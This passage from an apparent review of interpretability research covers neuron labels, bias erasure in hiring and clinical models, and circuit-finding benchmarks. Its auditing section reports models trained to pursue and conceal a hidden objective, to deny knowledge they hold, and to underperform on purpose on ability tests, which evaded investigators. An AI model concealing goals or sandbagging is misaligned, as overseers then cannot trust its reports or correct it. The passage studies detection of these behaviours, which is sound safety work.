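The main dispute is over how much the result depends on the standard for calling a neuron single-meaning. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the cutoff one chooses and on how many weak activations one counts.

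*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, relies less on such judgements because it tests how well descriptions predict neurons' activations. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with expert networks in place of single MLPs. AI agents examined each neuron and wrote a short description of it. Given only this description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage that such replacement could repair.

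These results support the view that the strong activations of many neurons have a describable role. But distinguishing strong activations from random text is a fairly easy test, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also raises the concern that conclusions about neurons depend on the texts used to study them. This matters because mechanistic interpretability was originally meant partly to predict behaviour in situations nobody had tested.

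Two other groups also defend neurons by examining what they contribute as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do. This conflicts with the results of Ameisen and colleagues, whose transcoders did better than neurons on every measure they used. Either result might not hold for other models or other ways of selecting neurons.

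If the case for neurons holds up, it removes several of the objections above, since neurons are part of the model and don't change with an autoencoder's random seed. The problem of completeness would remain. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a harmful plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons would have clear labels, but the plan would not appear in either. Similarly, neurons for a first name and for teamwork might together make "pleasant" more likely than "confident", though neither stands for a stereotype.

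Reconstructions can also leave out weak activations. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. That increase is small enough to accept for a simpler explanation of the model's general behaviour. But the loss is an average over the tokens in a large body of text, so the explanation could omit a name's influence on one adjective in a summary without noticeably changing the loss.

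## Studies of gender and race inside the model

Researchers traced gender through a language model's components several years before attribution graphs existed. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted a statistical method that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, suppose a drug gives some patients headaches, and they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug then affects their health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In a language model, changing a word in the prompt corresponds to giving the drug, and a neuron or attention head corresponds to the aspirin.

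### Gender bias in GPT-2

For the prompt "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". In their worked example these were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, $y$:

$$\mathrm{TE}=\frac{y(\text{man})}{y(\text{nurse})}-1=\frac{13.1}{0.14}-1\approx 92.6 .$$

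Now choose one component and let $z_w$ be its activation when the prompt contains the word $w$. The direct effect (NDE) comes from changing the word while holding the component at its old value. The indirect effect (NIE) comes from keeping the word and giving the component its new value:

$$\mathrm{NDE}=\frac{y(\text{man},z_{\text{nurse}})}{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{nurse}})}-1,\qquad \mathrm{NIE}=\frac{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{man}})}{y(\text{nurse},z_{\text{nurse}})}-1 .$$

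If setting one neuron to its "man" value raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, the neuron's indirect effect would be 1. Measuring an indirect effect is a form of activation patching.

To study neurons, the team combined 17 sentence openings with 169 professions, and replaced each profession with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring", which fits the nurse, and "was screaming", which fits the farmer, then changed "she" to "he".

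In GPT-2 small, changing the attention weights of 10 heads, mainly in the middle layers, had as much effect as changing those of all 144. Changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and more than half of these were in the embeddings or the first layer. The total effect on the profession prompts was 112 for the trained model and 0.12 for a model with random weights, so the effect comes from training.

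The separate indirect effects of GPT-2 small's neurons add up to 4.0, while changing the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Testing neurons one at a time would therefore have missed nearly all of the joint effect. For attention heads, the sum of the separate effects was close to the joint effect.

The total effect also mixes the stereotype with the ordinary meaning of words. If GPT-2 had given "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", the ratio would have been 1, but the total effect would still have been 12.1, because "he" is the right pronoun for "man". A head or neuron with a large indirect effect may therefore carry the correct gender of "man" rather than a stereotype about nurses. Switching it off could damage the model's grammar without removing the stereotype.

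### Finding a direction and removing it

Later studies mostly looked for directions in the residual stream that represent gender or race. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained linear probes on a chat model's activations to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Shifting the activations along such directions changed the model's answers, so the model could both store and use this information.

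A researcher can also find a direction without training a probe. Let $\mu_W$ be the average activation over texts about women and $\mu_M$ the average over matching texts about men. The direction $u$ is the difference between them, scaled to length 1, and the simplest edit subtracts everything that lies along it:

$$u=\frac{\mu_W-\mu_M}{\|\mu_W-\mu_M\|},\qquad h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u .$$

Suppose a model's states each have two numbers, with $\mu_W=(6,8)$ and $\mu_M=(3,4)$. The difference is (3, 4), so $u=(0.6,0.8)$. If the state for Maria's application is (10, 5), then $u\cdot h=10$, and the edit changes the state to (4, −3). If the state for Thomas's application is (7, 1), then $u\cdot h=5$, and the edit also changes the state to (4, −3). The later layers therefore receive the same state for both applications.

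Both states have moved a long way, though, and (4, −3) may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. A gentler version, called affine concept editing, moves each state to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups:

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h-b)\,u,\qquad b=\tfrac12\,(u\cdot\mu_W+u\cdot\mu_M).$$

Here $b=7.5$, and both applications end up at (8.5, 3), only 2.5 units from where each started. In a real model the states for two names differ in many directions, so removing one direction doesn't make them identical.

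### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear predictor can get no information about group membership from a set of activations if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear predictor's average score over a group equals its score on the group's average activation. If those averages are the same, no linear predictor can do better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer.

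Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}P\,W\,\big(h-\mathbb E[h]\big).$$

The matrix $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with group membership, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling.

The guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the edit, and it covers only linear readers. In the earlier example of two numbers that have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men, both groups can average (0, 0), which satisfies the condition, yet a nonlinear step recovers gender perfectly. A transformer's later layers contain many such steps. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear reader without destroying useful information, unless the person making the edit knows in detail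 how the data arose.

Belrose et al. used LEACE to remove linearly readable gender information from BERT's representations of short biographies. A linear classifier used these representations to predict each person's profession. Before the edit, the rate at which it correctly identified a profession differed between women and men by a root-mean-square average of 0.198 across professions. The edit reduced this gap to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, so most of the reduction was lost even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those representations better than chance.

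### How traces survive

A theorem by He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, suggests one reason for this. Suppose an edit leaves a single number for each person, with these values for a population of 200:

| | Nurses | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 2 (80 people) | −3 (20 people) |
| Men | 5 (20 people) | 0 (80 people) |

The average is 1 for both women and men, so the edit meets LEACE's condition. But every nurse with a 2 is a woman and every nurse with a 5 is a man, and the number separates female from male surgeons just as well.

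One might try to equalise the averages within each profession too. If nurses then have the average $m_N$ and surgeons $m_S$, regardless of gender, the overall averages for women and men differ by

$$(0.8-0.2)\,(m_N-m_S),$$

because 80% of the women but only 20% of the men are nurses. This is zero only if $m_N=m_S$, which would mean that a linear reader could no longer predict profession either. He and colleagues prove that the conflict arises whenever the attribute and the task are associated. They confirmed it on representations of photographs and chest X-rays, so how much it matters for text remains to be tested. A developer has to choose between leaving gender readable within professions and leaving profession as a clue to gender.

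*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) shows how much a single direction can miss. It examined word embeddings that other researchers had edited to remove gender. The embeddings came from models older than transformers and gave each word one fixed vector. The edit set the gender component of words such as "nurse" to zero, so "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing one direction had barely changed the distances between words.

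Gonen and Goldberg had an algorithm sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words correctly classified 88.9% of another 4,000.

The test is somewhat harsh, because words such as "bra" and "breastfeeding" are related by topic, and any useful embedding will keep them close. LEACE might also have removed more, since words that form two clear clusters usually have different averages. The result still matters for a job application, where a hobby, a college and a writing style can together indicate gender even if none of them lies along the direction between "he" and "she". Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* (2024), instead divides a transformer's representation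 into concepts and removes those that contribute most to predicting an attribute such as gender.

### Editing race and gender out of hiring decisions

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied these ideas to decisions like the one about Maria's application. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real IT résumés, changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a long statement of fairness principles. The reported gaps are averages over the four instructions.

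In this simple setting the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were small. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points.

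The effect of each detail depended on the others. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, as in most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues audited. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

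Part of the increase may have occurred because more candidates were near Mistral's threshold. In the simple setting it accepted 87% of candidates, most of whom were probably so far above the threshold that a small effect from the name didn't change the decision. With realistic context it accepted 40%. If the name shifts the difference between the logits of "Yes" and "No" by a fixed amount $\delta$, an acceptance rate $p$ changes by about $\delta\,p(1-p)$. A gap of 11 points at 40% then implies $\delta\approx0.46$, which would produce a gap of about 5 points at 87%. The observed gap was 2 points, so this rough estimate suggests that the context also increased the name's influence.

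The models' written reasoning did not reveal this bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Given the same résumé, it chose to interview "Tamika Williams", citing her strong fundamentals, and rejected "Todd Baker", citing in part his lack of experience at modern technology companies.

To reduce the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of four open models. They computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial prompts, then moved the activations at every token and layer to the midpoint along both directions. They used the midpoint because completely removing the directions had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

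The edit reduced the gaps to below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 in all. It also worked on college affiliation, which was absent from the artificial prompts. In one experiment, anonymous résumés listed an alumni network at Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates, and the edit removed most of this preference. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, but the success of an edit based on names suggests that race explains much of the effect.

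Such transfer was not guaranteed. Karvonen and Marks cite work by Nguyen and Tan, who removed a learned race subspace from two smaller models. This reduced bias by about half but generalised poorly to other prompt templates.

To measure the cost, they used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and the average acceptance rate.

| Model | MMLU before and after | Acceptance with realistic context, before and after |
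|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance primarily to the correction of bias, but this cannot fully explain the 13.5-point increase for Gemma-3 12B. If race and gender each caused a gap of 12 points, about the largest average they report, the overall rate would be 12 points below that of the most favoured group, Black women. Raising everyone to that group's rate would add only 12 points, so the edit must also have made this model more lenient in general.

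The edit also lacks LEACE's guarantee. Karvonen and Marks divide each coordinate of the difference between the group averages by that coordinate's standard deviation, then remove the resulting direction. In the example with the difference (3, 4), standard deviations of 1 and 2 would give a direction proportional to (3, 2). Removing it would leave a difference of about (−0.9, 1.4) between the averages, which a linear reader could still use. The evidence for the edit is therefore the measured drop in bias. This is good evidence for yes-or-no decisions on these prompts, but equal acceptance rates can hide individual decisions that change with the name, and the experiments did not cover free text such as summaries.

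In an exploratory analysis, the paper also traced models' decisions back to SAE features to try to predict which models would become biased. Models in which more of the influential features concerned race or gender tended to show more bias later. The paper draws no firm conclusion from this, because it covered few models and there were many ways to choose the features.

### Race and gender in clinical text

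Two studies from 2025 looked at how models represent patients. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sharma and colleagues used activation patching and found gender concentrated in the MLPs of the middle layers. Replacing those activations changed the patient's gender in generated case descriptions and shifted predictions that correlate with gender, such as the risk of depression. Race was more spread out, and patching could only partly change it.

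Ahsan and Wallace then tested sparse autoencoders in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* In Google's Gemma-2 models, they found a feature associated with Black people that activated on "African American" but also on words such as "incarceration". When they strengthened it, the model assigned a higher probability to a patient becoming belligerent. This is causal evidence of a harmful association that someone looking only at the model's answers might not have thought to test for.

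Using the feature to reduce bias was less successful. It helped in simple settings but made little difference in more realistic clinical tasks. One possible reason is that a dictionary can divide race among several features, as in the earlier example of a "Maria" feature that takes over from a "woman" feature, so suppressing one would leave the others in place. The difference between group averages doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides the concept. This may partly explain why the hiring edit worked better, although the models and tasks also differed.

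### Steering towards counterfactual fairness

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026) connects these edits to Kusner's definition, under which a prediction should be the same as if the person had belonged to another group. The framework creates a counterfactual version of each record, finds the layer that contributes most to the effect of race, separates direct from indirect effects, and adds a vector to that layer's activations to reduce the total effect.

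The framework is meant for any transformer, but its only test used TabPFN v2, which makes predictions from tables of data and doesn't generate text. The two tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting whether defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. In both tables, race was a column with two values.

Kusner's definition requires a causal model, and Anderson and colleagues use a language model in its place. They changed only the race column in one set of pairs. In the other, Llama 3 8B also rewrote any facts it treated as influenced by race. They discarded rewrites that conflicted with causal links estimated from the data by an algorithm that assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. If this filter misses Llama's errors, the method will reduce the wrong effect.

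The table shows how much steering changed the effect of race, measured as the average difference in predicted probability between the two versions of a record. Changes in accuracy are in brackets, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Pairs used to find the vector | Infection task | Reoffending task |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, race column only | −0.154 (−0.055) | −0.089 (−0.043) |
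| Infection, rewritten by Llama | −0.021 (0) | −0.018 (−0.020) |
| Reoffending, race column only | −0.125 (−0.010*) | +0.165 (−0.025*) |
| Reoffending, rewritten by Llama | −0.088 (0) | −0.046 (−0.006*) |

Steering reduced the effect of race in seven of the eight cases, including all four where the vector came from the other task. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents race similarly in both tasks. In the eighth case, steering increased the effect, even though the vector came from the same task.

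There are reasons to doubt that the vector removes race from the computation. The layer they chose was the best candidate, but disabling it reduced the effect of race by only 1.6%. Adding a fixed vector also moves both versions of a record by the same amount:

$$(h+\alpha v)-(h'+\alpha v)=h-h' .$$

The difference between the two versions at that layer is unchanged. If the predictions become more alike, the rest of the network must be responding less to that difference from the new position, and it may respond less to other differences too. The mediation results fit this explanation. In several settings the indirect effect, which passes through the steered layer, stayed the same or rose slightly, and most of the reduction was in the direct effect.

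### What independence would require

Software can make generated text independent of an applicant's name without any interpretability, by replacing every name and pronoun with a placeholder before the model reads the application and restoring them afterwards. Maria's and Thomas's applications then become the same prompt, so the model's probabilities are the same. This proof covers every pair of applications that differ only in the replaced words, including pairs nobody has tested.

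A placeholder does not cover proxies, such as the colleges in the anonymous résumés. An internal edit might catch these without anyone having to list them. But to offer the same certainty as a placeholder, it would have to make the states for both versions identical at every position of some layer, so that all later layers receive the same input. Otherwise, someone must show that no later layer can use the remaining difference. None of these studies meets either condition.

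| Study | What it shows about dependence | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Which parts of GPT-2 carry the effect of a gendered word on a pronoun | It blocks nothing, and the effect includes correct grammar |
| *LEACE* | No linear reader can recover the attribute from the fitted data | Nonlinear readers, and differences within a profession |
| Karvonen and Marks | Small gaps in interview decisions, even with a college as proxy | Other proxies, individual decisions and free text |
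| Ahsan and Wallace | One feature links race to a harmful prediction | Other features that carry race |
| Anderson and colleagues | A smaller average effect of race in most tests on tables | The difference at the steered layer is unchanged |

The hiring study provides the closest evidence for a deployed use, because it tested a proxy and took its directions from different prompts. But models that looked fair under four different instructions became biased when the prompt included a page about company culture, so a clean result may be a poor guide to how a model will behave on another prompt. An edited model could also become biased in a context the tests did not include.

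## Tests of the methods on models whose workings are known

Nobody knows exactly what a trained model computes, so a researcher who claims that certain attention heads carry a name's influence into a summary cannot check the claim against a known answer. The circuit of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is itself a hypothesis, although later researchers used it to evaluate automated searches. If the true circuit contained those 26 heads and four others, a search that correctly found all 30 would appear to have made four mistakes when compared with the published circuit.

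To check their methods against correct answers, researchers have built models to implement known algorithms, trained secrets into models for others to find, and applied the methods to random networks, which have learned nothing.

### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". An MLP writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers up to the current position. For the text "xacx", the MLP writes 1, 0, 0, 1 and the head writes 1, ½, ⅓, ½. The MLP and the head write to separate dimensions of the residual stream.

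The architecture also requires an attention block before this MLP and another MLP at the end, but neither does anything. An explanation that gives either of them a role is therefore wrong. Nobody could reject an explanation of GPT-2 on these grounds with the same certainty.

However, compiled models are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features don't overlap, so they can't test whether a method separates overlapping features. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore used gradient descent to train transformers that contain a chosen circuit.

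A program can add three numbers by computing $s=a+b$ and then $s+c$. For the input (1, 2, 3), $s$ is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), $s$ is 9. Copying this 9 into the first run makes the program return $9+3=12$. The researchers assign $s$ to one part of the transformer, copy that part's activation from the second run into the first, and penalise any output other than 12.

This still allows parts with no assigned role to affect the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies whenever replacing the activation of an unassigned part changes the output. Without this penalty, parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output.

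The resulting collection has 86 small models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Gupta and colleagues tested five search methods on 16 of them, measuring how reliably each method ranked true connections above false ones. ACDC, which deletes connections one at a time, did better than three of the others. It was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, attribution patching with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. Earlier comparisons against circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between ACDC and one of the three methods it beat here, so knowing the true circuits changed the result.

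Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple models won't give faithful results on large ones. But they also noticed that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because training had continued until the circuits were perfect. This could explain why ordinary attribution patching did badly, in which case its failure was due more to the planted circuits than to the method.

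### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, with one planted circuit as a check. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and final scores come from a private test set.

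One track asks methods to find circuits. It measures the faithfulness $f(C)$ of a circuit $C$ with the recovery score from activation patching, applied to the whole circuit at once. A value of 0 means that the circuit does no better than a network with every component replaced, and 1 means that it prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the whole model does. Methods must submit circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, where $k$ is the fraction of connections kept, and receive two scores:

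$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards strong performance on the task, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the model. If $f$ is 0.5 for the smaller half of the circuits and 1.5 for the larger half, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size, but CMD is 0.5 instead of 0.

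Attribution patching with integrated gradients generally did best on both scores. The table compares its two versions with other methods on the indirect object task, using the planted circuit and GPT-2 small. On the planted circuit, a score of 1 means the method ranked every true connection above every false one.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
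|---|---|---|
| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Patching each connection separately gives its exact individual effect. This method had the best result on GPT-2 but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly there because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples, and because it ignores the joint effects of connections. The GPT-2 and planted-circuit scores also measure different things, because the correct circuit is known only in the planted case. For GPT-2, the benchmark measures how well a circuit imitates the model, which several different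 circuits might do.

Performance also depends on the task. On the copying task described earlier, Makou and colleagues compared circuits of the same size in the four larger models. Circuits found by ACDC reached 79 to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those found by attribution patching with integrated gradients reached only 2 to 15%.

### Higher scores and what they reward

Later entries raised the benchmark's scores considerably. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of four methods reached a CPR of 2.43 on the indirect object task in GPT-2, up from 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs. Both had a CMD of 0.03, so the combination did not visibly match the model any better.

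*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6, while the next-best entry scored 1.95. Its method trains a ranking of components so that circuits of every size perform well. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, so a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the model does. This can happen when a circuit omits components that suppress the right answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. They also note that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because its largest circuit is the whole network, which reproduces the model's behavior by definition.

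Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, add a test that removes the circuit. Their "kill" score measures how much of the behaviour disappears, and their "net" score subtracts the average damage to other tasks. Without that subtraction, a circuit could score well by including parts that the model needs for everything. The circuits found by their own search method beat the Matryoshka circuits on both scores and on CMD.

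The search also accounts for backup heads by holding randomly chosen later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the groups in the indirect object circuit without this step, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14. With it, the backup name movers scored 0.60 and the primary ones 1.16.

### Whether a circuit makes the model's mistakes

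A model's errors can partly test a proposed circuit even when the model's workings are not known. If the circuit is the model's method for a task, it should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this on GPT-2 small, where an error means preferring the repeated name to the indirect object. Under mean ablation, one manual and three automated circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but reproduced only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. The manual circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors, although it kept 95.6% of the average logit difference by their measure.

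Some of this gap might arise because errors tend to be close decisions, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers that were equally close, and the gap remained for every circuit on this task, though it shrank or vanished in some others. They then restored 63 head-position pairs that the manual circuit had left out. These pairs had little effect on the average, but restoring them raised the share of reproduced errors on 26,000 new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

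If a name changes only 2% of a model's hiring decisions, the heads responsible could be missing from a circuit in the same way.

### Looking for a variable that may not exist

The benchmark's other track tests whether methods can find where a model stores an intermediate result. Researchers write down an algorithm the model might use, such as adding two numbers and carrying the 1. For 17 + 25 the carried digit is 1, and for 30 + 47 it is 0. Copying the 0 into the first sum changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. A method gets credit if copying the activations it selected from the second sum into the first also makes the language model answer 32.

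Distributed alignment search, which uses the algorithm to learn directions, did best overall. It isolated a city's country in 58% of Llama's cases, averaged over layers, compared with 53% for selecting single dimensions of the activations and 50% for selecting SAE features. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features were no better than single dimensions for this purpose.

No method did well at finding the carried digit, and on Gemma-2 results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have no such variable. This is plausible because Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate of the sum with a separately computed last digit. A low score on an ordinary model can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the researchers guessed the wrong algorithm.

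High scores may also come from the flexibility of the method. In the 2025 shared task, more flexible methods raised the score for countries from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear method may learn the variable itself, as a large probe can, and so find features that the model doesn't contain.

### Simple baselines in AxBench

AxBench, which Wu, Arora and colleagues published in January 2025, uses 500 concepts taken from the published descriptions of SAE features in Gemma-2 models. For each concept, language models generate labelled texts that do or don't contain it. A method must detect the concept in new texts and steer the model, which means changing its activations so that its replies express the concept.

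The difference between two average activations detected concepts with a score of about 0.94, compared with about 0.70 for SAE features and 0.5 for chance. For steering, a language model scored replies from 0 to 2 on whether they expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9, while SAE features scored less than 0.2.

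The comparison puts SAEs at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the difference of averages uses labelled examples and the SAEs learned their features without any. The choice of features also mattered, because each feature's description was based on the texts that activate it. Such a description may not show what the feature does to the output, as with the two "green" features in Claude. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov instead selected features by their effect on the output. They reported two to three times better steering, close to that of methods trained with labels, so some SAE features are useful for steering after all.

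### Hidden objectives and secrets

Auditing games more closely resemble the situation of someone who doesn't know what to look for. In a March 2025 study, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model also began to exploit others, including some that training had never rewarded, and didn't disclose the objective of exploiting these biases when asked.

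Four teams that knew nothing about the training investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only prompt the model and failed to identify the objective. This doesn't show that access to the weights explains the other teams' success, because they also had the training data, which described the biases in plain English. In a follow-up, the researchers found that the model would state its objective if they had it write the user's side of a conversation, a method that requires no interpretability.

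*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński and colleagues, October 2025) includes a case similar to the question about names. A model produced advice suited to a woman, but its answers denied any knowledge of the user's gender. The investigators compared internal tools, including the logit lens and SAEs, with methods that use only text. In most settings, the best method was to write the first few words of the model's reply and have the model continue it. The internal tools also helped, and they can reveal information that a model has been trained to withhold when questioned directly.

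AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another language model to generate varied prompts. Several tools that worked well in isolation didn't make the agent more successful, perhaps partly because it had to decide which of a tool's many results to pursue.

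In most of these games every model is hiding something, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms. To address this, the UK AI Security Institute ran a game in 2025 with five models, only some of which deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. The investigators could not reliably tell which ones did. Text-based methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Probes looked more promising but were also unreliable.

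### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A random network is the purest test for false alarms. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran this test on SAEs, using Pythia models with up to about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then described the features and used its descriptions to predict where the features would be active. The predictions were about as accurate as those for the trained models.

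A layer with random weights still turns the token "nurse" into much the same vector each time it occurs, and that vector differs from the one for "surgeon". An SAE can recover this pattern as a feature, and "active on the word nurse" describes it accurately. But the feature comes from the text, and the network has computed nothing about nurses. A readable feature with an accurate description is therefore no evidence that training produced it or that the model uses it.

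Defenders of SAEs reply that average scores hide differences in the kinds of features found. Features in random networks mostly mark particular tokens, while trained models also have features for abstract properties that many different words can express. A revised version of the study by Heap and colleagues supports this, and recommends measuring how abstract features are and always including a random network for comparison. Defenders can also point to interventions, such as replacing Texas features with California features, which made Claude answer "Sacramento". A random network has no such behaviour to change.

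Both replies are sound for features that someone has tested in these ways, but those features are a small fraction of any dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., 2026) raises a further doubt. On artificial data with known features, its SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real models, SAEs with feature directions fixed at random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common measures.

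Intervention methods also need to be tested on models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues (2025) used a very flexible nonlinear map to match an algorithm for the indirect object task to such models. When they swapped the "variables" the map found, the output matched the algorithm's prediction 100% of the time, even though the models couldn't do the task, so the algorithm had come from the map. (The section "Mathematical results on the limits of explanation" covers the theorem behind this result.) The gender effect that Vig and colleagues measured in GPT-2 does pass this control.

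### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

Planted mechanisms may be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on one narrow topic, as in many auditing games. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of unrelated text, and the difference alone revealed the topic. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of this trace. In AuditBench, hidden behaviours were easier to find in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on examples of the behaviour. A natural bias absorbed from millions of scattered texts may leave no such concentrated trace.

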